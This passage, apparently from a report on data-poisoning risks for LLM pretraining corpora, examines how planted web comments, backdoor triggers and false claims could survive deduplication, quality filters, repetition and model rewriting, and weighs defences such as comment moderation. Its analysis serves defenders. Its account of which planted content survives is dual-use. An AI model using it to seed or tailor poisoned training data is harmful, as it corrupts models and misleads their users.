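Real software usually compares short sequences of words, but the result is much the same. FineWeb's settings target pairs that are at least 75 percent similar, so such a filter would treat the two pages as unrelated.

The test's design may also have contributed. The sample came from a single crawl and included only about 6,200 pages with comments, so it probably contained few duplicates of any kind.

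A search for repeated passages within documents could catch identical comments, but the version in *Olmo 3* marks only passages of 500 bytes or more. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, which is probably less than 250 bytes. A lower limit would catch more of them, but it would also remove quotations, legal phrases and other short text that legitimate pages share. It would still miss comments that make the same claim in different words.

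Developers also lose information when they delete copies. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that text with many copies tends to be of slightly better quality, but its developers deliberately gave up that signal. *RefinedGAW* records how often crawlers captured each text, partly so that users can sample by frequency. However, giving frequently copied text more weight would reward networks that copy their own pages.

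### Quality thresholds as a ranking contest

If a developer keeps only the best-scoring documents, corpus seeders, like search spammers, need their pages to outrank others. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that the developers scored 6.5 billion web documents with a quality classifier and selected the top 10 percent. That left room for about 650 million documents, compared with ten on a page of search results.

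A seeder who adds documents barely raises the lowest score that gets in. Suppose a campaign added a million documents to the 6.5 billion and all of them scored in the top tenth. The developers would keep 650.1 million documents, 649.1 million of them honest. The share of honest documents that got in would fall from 10 percent to 9.986 percent. That loss would be too small to set off the costly bidding that Berman and Katona describe. If the developers used a fixed score as the threshold, the new documents would displace nothing.

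Thresholds in current open pipelines vary. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered multilingual collection, keeps 10 percent of documents in widely used languages. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scored 322 million documents and kept the 16.1 percent that were above the median for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. Only 12.5 percent would have passed if the three scores were unrelated, so documents that score well on one measure tend to score well on the others.

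Nvidia is less strict. Its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists medium-quality web pages among the model's training data. Web pages and rewritten versions of them make up about 49 percent of the tokens in the first three quarters of training and 38 percent in the last quarter, when the mixture favours higher-quality data.

Many developers train on their preferred text several times. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list how often they planned to repeat each source. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a simpler scheme of four passes over one high-quality collection.

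| Training data | What the developers kept | Times they repeated favoured text |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, web pages | 3.15 billion of 9.67 billion documents, about a third | Up to 7 |
| Droste and colleagues, English web pages | High-quality and synthetic tiers, nothing from the medium tier | 2 to 6 |
| Droste and colleagues, one German web collection | The top tenth by educational score | 8.4 |
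| *Loop the Loopies!* | One high-quality tier of about 570 billion tokens | 4 |

The 8.4 is a planned figure. The first training phase used about 20 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens available, so the model probably processed that German text about seven times.

Repetition can cancel the protection that a threshold gives. If a seeded document has a chance p of passing and the developer trains on the surviving text r times, the expected number of exposures is

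exposures = p × r

With no quality threshold and no repetition, a seeded document has an expected 1 exposure. If the developer keeps only the top tenth of documents and trains on each four times, a seeded document of average quality has an expected 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 exposures, so the threshold helps. A well-written one with an even chance of passing has an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as many as with no threshold or repetition. When the developer trains on each selected document four times, selection reduces exposure only if fewer than one in four seeded documents passes. Later exposures may have less effect, since *Olmo 3* cites research showing rapidly diminishing returns when a model trains on the same document more than a handful of times.

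Strict thresholds also discard useful text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* found that keeping 15 percent of French or Spanish documents produced better models than keeping 10 percent. In *FLUX* (2026), a standard set of filters that accept or reject whole documents improved test scores but removed 44.8 percent of the tokens.

Yandex's developers measured how many useful pages were missing from their corpus. They searched the web for pages that answered test questions and confirmed that training on those pages improved a model's scores. They then checked whether the useful pages among the top five results were in the corpus. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 35 percent were in the final corpus, filters had discarded 24 percent from the raw collection, and 41 percent had never been collected. The filters had therefore rejected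 about two fifths of the useful pages that reached them. The developers later doubled the raw collection and redesigned the filters, so these figures describe an earlier pipeline.

Better classifiers require a lot of computation. Yandex found that a classifier with 500 million parameters had rejected valuable pages that one with 8 billion parameters rated highly. Running the larger classifier on the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers ran faster classifiers first and used the large one on only about 5 percent of the documents. This sequence kept about 95 percent of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation. A developer could run a slow check for seeded text at the same late stage, since documents that earlier filters discard can do no harm.

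Classifiers also accept text they should reject. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia noticed, after training had begun, that some translated advertisements and everyday conversations had received high quality scores. For the released version of the dataset, Nvidia added a check by a language model, which removed about 10.6 percent of the tokens. The documents were harmless but uninformative, and nobody had written them to deceive a classifier.

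Filters that judge whole documents let planted comments through with good articles and, as *FLUX* points out, discard good passages on messy pages. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) select good documents, then score each sentence and delete the weak ones. This could remove a clumsy planted comment from a good page, though it would probably keep a fluent one.

Some newer classifiers are designed to assess truth as well as form. *Edu-QuRating* includes factual accuracy in its scores, as do Gan and colleagues, but the scoring models assess the text without looking anything up. Gan and colleagues train a model of only 300 million parameters to imitate the judgements of much larger ones. Even large language models' judgements about errors in Poison Fountain's output often differed from those of human reviewers, so a small classifier is unlikely to detect a plausible falsehood about an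 obscure subject.

### Rewriting documents before training

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner prose. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia applied five rewriting prompts to medium-high-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia wanted more good training text, but rewriting also changes what remains of a seeded document.

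Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the quality filters. For each type of attack, they planted text in about 250 to 310 pages and split the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
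| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text and discards odd wording. Crude attack strings have no meaning, so they almost disappear. A backdoor needs both a trigger and a planted behaviour, so a harmful answer without its trigger cannot teach a model the backdoor. A belief claim doesn't depend on its exact wording, and about two thirds of these claims survived paraphrasing.

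Rewriting protects a model less in practice than in this test, because developers usually keep the original pages too. Droste and colleagues trained on both high-quality web pages and synthetic versions of such pages. An attack string that rewriting removes from a page can still reach the model through the original. To get the full protection, a developer would have to train only on the rewritten text.

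Rewriting could even strengthen a planted belief. Suppose a developer keeps the original page and adds five rewritten versions, and the claim survives in each with a probability of 65 percent. The corpus will then contain, on average,

1 + 5 × 0.65 ≈ 4.3

versions of the claim instead of one. They will also differ in wording, so a filter that looks for copies may keep them all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models truly learned knowledge, and could retrieve it when needed, if the training text presented it in varied forms. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so nobody knows how large this effect would be for planted claims.

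Translation can also let in pages that an English-language filter would discard in their original language. Nvidia's developers translated web pages from nine languages, including Russian and Chinese, into English and kept the ones that scored well.

### Comments, origins and dates

Website owners can stop a planted comment before any crawler sees it. They already have reason to, since spam annoys readers and Google lists comment spam as a violation. Graf and colleagues recommend that sites require accounts, limit how fast people can post and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Limiting posting speed suits the problem well because a seeder who comments on random pages needs a very large number of attempts.

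A few software companies could close many open comment forms by requiring accounts by default. In the researchers' larger scan, WordPress appeared on 85 percent of the pages with comment software and accounted for about four fifths of the pages that accepted comments without an account. Requiring accounts would also discourage some genuine readers, and it would not stop a seeder who creates accounts. Moderators have to delete comments before a crawler visits, because deletion does not change a copy that an archive has already stored.

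An older remedy for comment spam is for a site to mark links so that they pass no ranking credit, which takes away much of a search spammer's reward. This does nothing against corpus seeding, because a seeder wants crawlers to collect the words, and the mark does not affect those.

Graf and colleagues propose three measures for AI developers but test none of them. The first is to handle comments separately from the main text, either by deleting them or by giving them their own quality filter. Deletion is already practical, since the developers of *RefinedGAW* ran their text extractor with comments switched off, though not to stop seeding. A corpus without comments would lose readers' corrections and useful discussions, and the method works only if the software recognises which part of a page is the comment section.

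They also propose filtering by origin, so that pages with open comment forms receive less weight or a closer check. About 3.4 percent of crawled pages have comments, and 23 percent of such pages accept them without an account, so the rule would affect

0.034 × 0.23 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percent of pages

That is a small cost, but the rule would miss comments from registered accounts and everything on websites that seeders own.

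Their remaining proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page over time and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Honest readers add comments too, so the check would flag many harmless pages. It also needs an earlier snapshot, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl were new to the archive. *RefinedGAW* kept the records such a check would need, including timestamps and links between versions of a page. But 68 percent of its unique texts appeared in only one crawl, so a developer who accepted only text confirmed by a second crawl would lose most of the corpus.

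*Olmo 3* keeps the newest of several near-copies, which favours the version of a page that this check is meant to catch. If a crawler stored a page in 2022 and again in 2024, after someone had planted a comment on it, the pipeline would probably keep the 2024 version. Keeping the oldest version would avoid the comment but lose later corrections.

Checks on publication dates would require developers to keep information they now throw away. Gan and colleagues compared their pipeline with those behind FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC and found that none of the four extracted such metadata. They use publication dates for a different purpose, to help identify text that goes out of date. A site owner can put a false date on a page, so the date of the crawl is more reliable.

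DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl and removing harmful material before the next models train on it. The lab considers this most urgent for smaller developers and those who release open models, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously.

### How search-era defences carry over

| Defence | Against corpus seeding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Loses force | Crawlers can collect a page whatever its rank |
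| Warning labels | Lose force | The label is on the results page, and crawlers store the site's own page |
| Links that pass no ranking credit | Lose force | The seeder needs the comment's text, which the mark does not affect |
| Removal from a search index | Loses force | Most developers use other crawls; it still works when a corpus comes from the same index |
| Link analysis | Needs change | It can guide a crawler, but honest sites can score low and a planted comment shares its host's score |
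| Crawl budgets | Keep force | They limit large campaigns, though a few hundred pages can still get in |
| Domain blocklists | Need change | Entries need dates and information about ownership, and republished text escapes them |
| Duplicate removal | Keeps force | It limits copies of whole pages, but misses short passages on different pages |
| Spam and quality classifiers | Need change | They mostly judge whole pages by their form, and developers may repeat whatever passes |
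| Comment moderation | Keeps force | It stops planted text at the source if it acts before the crawler arrives |
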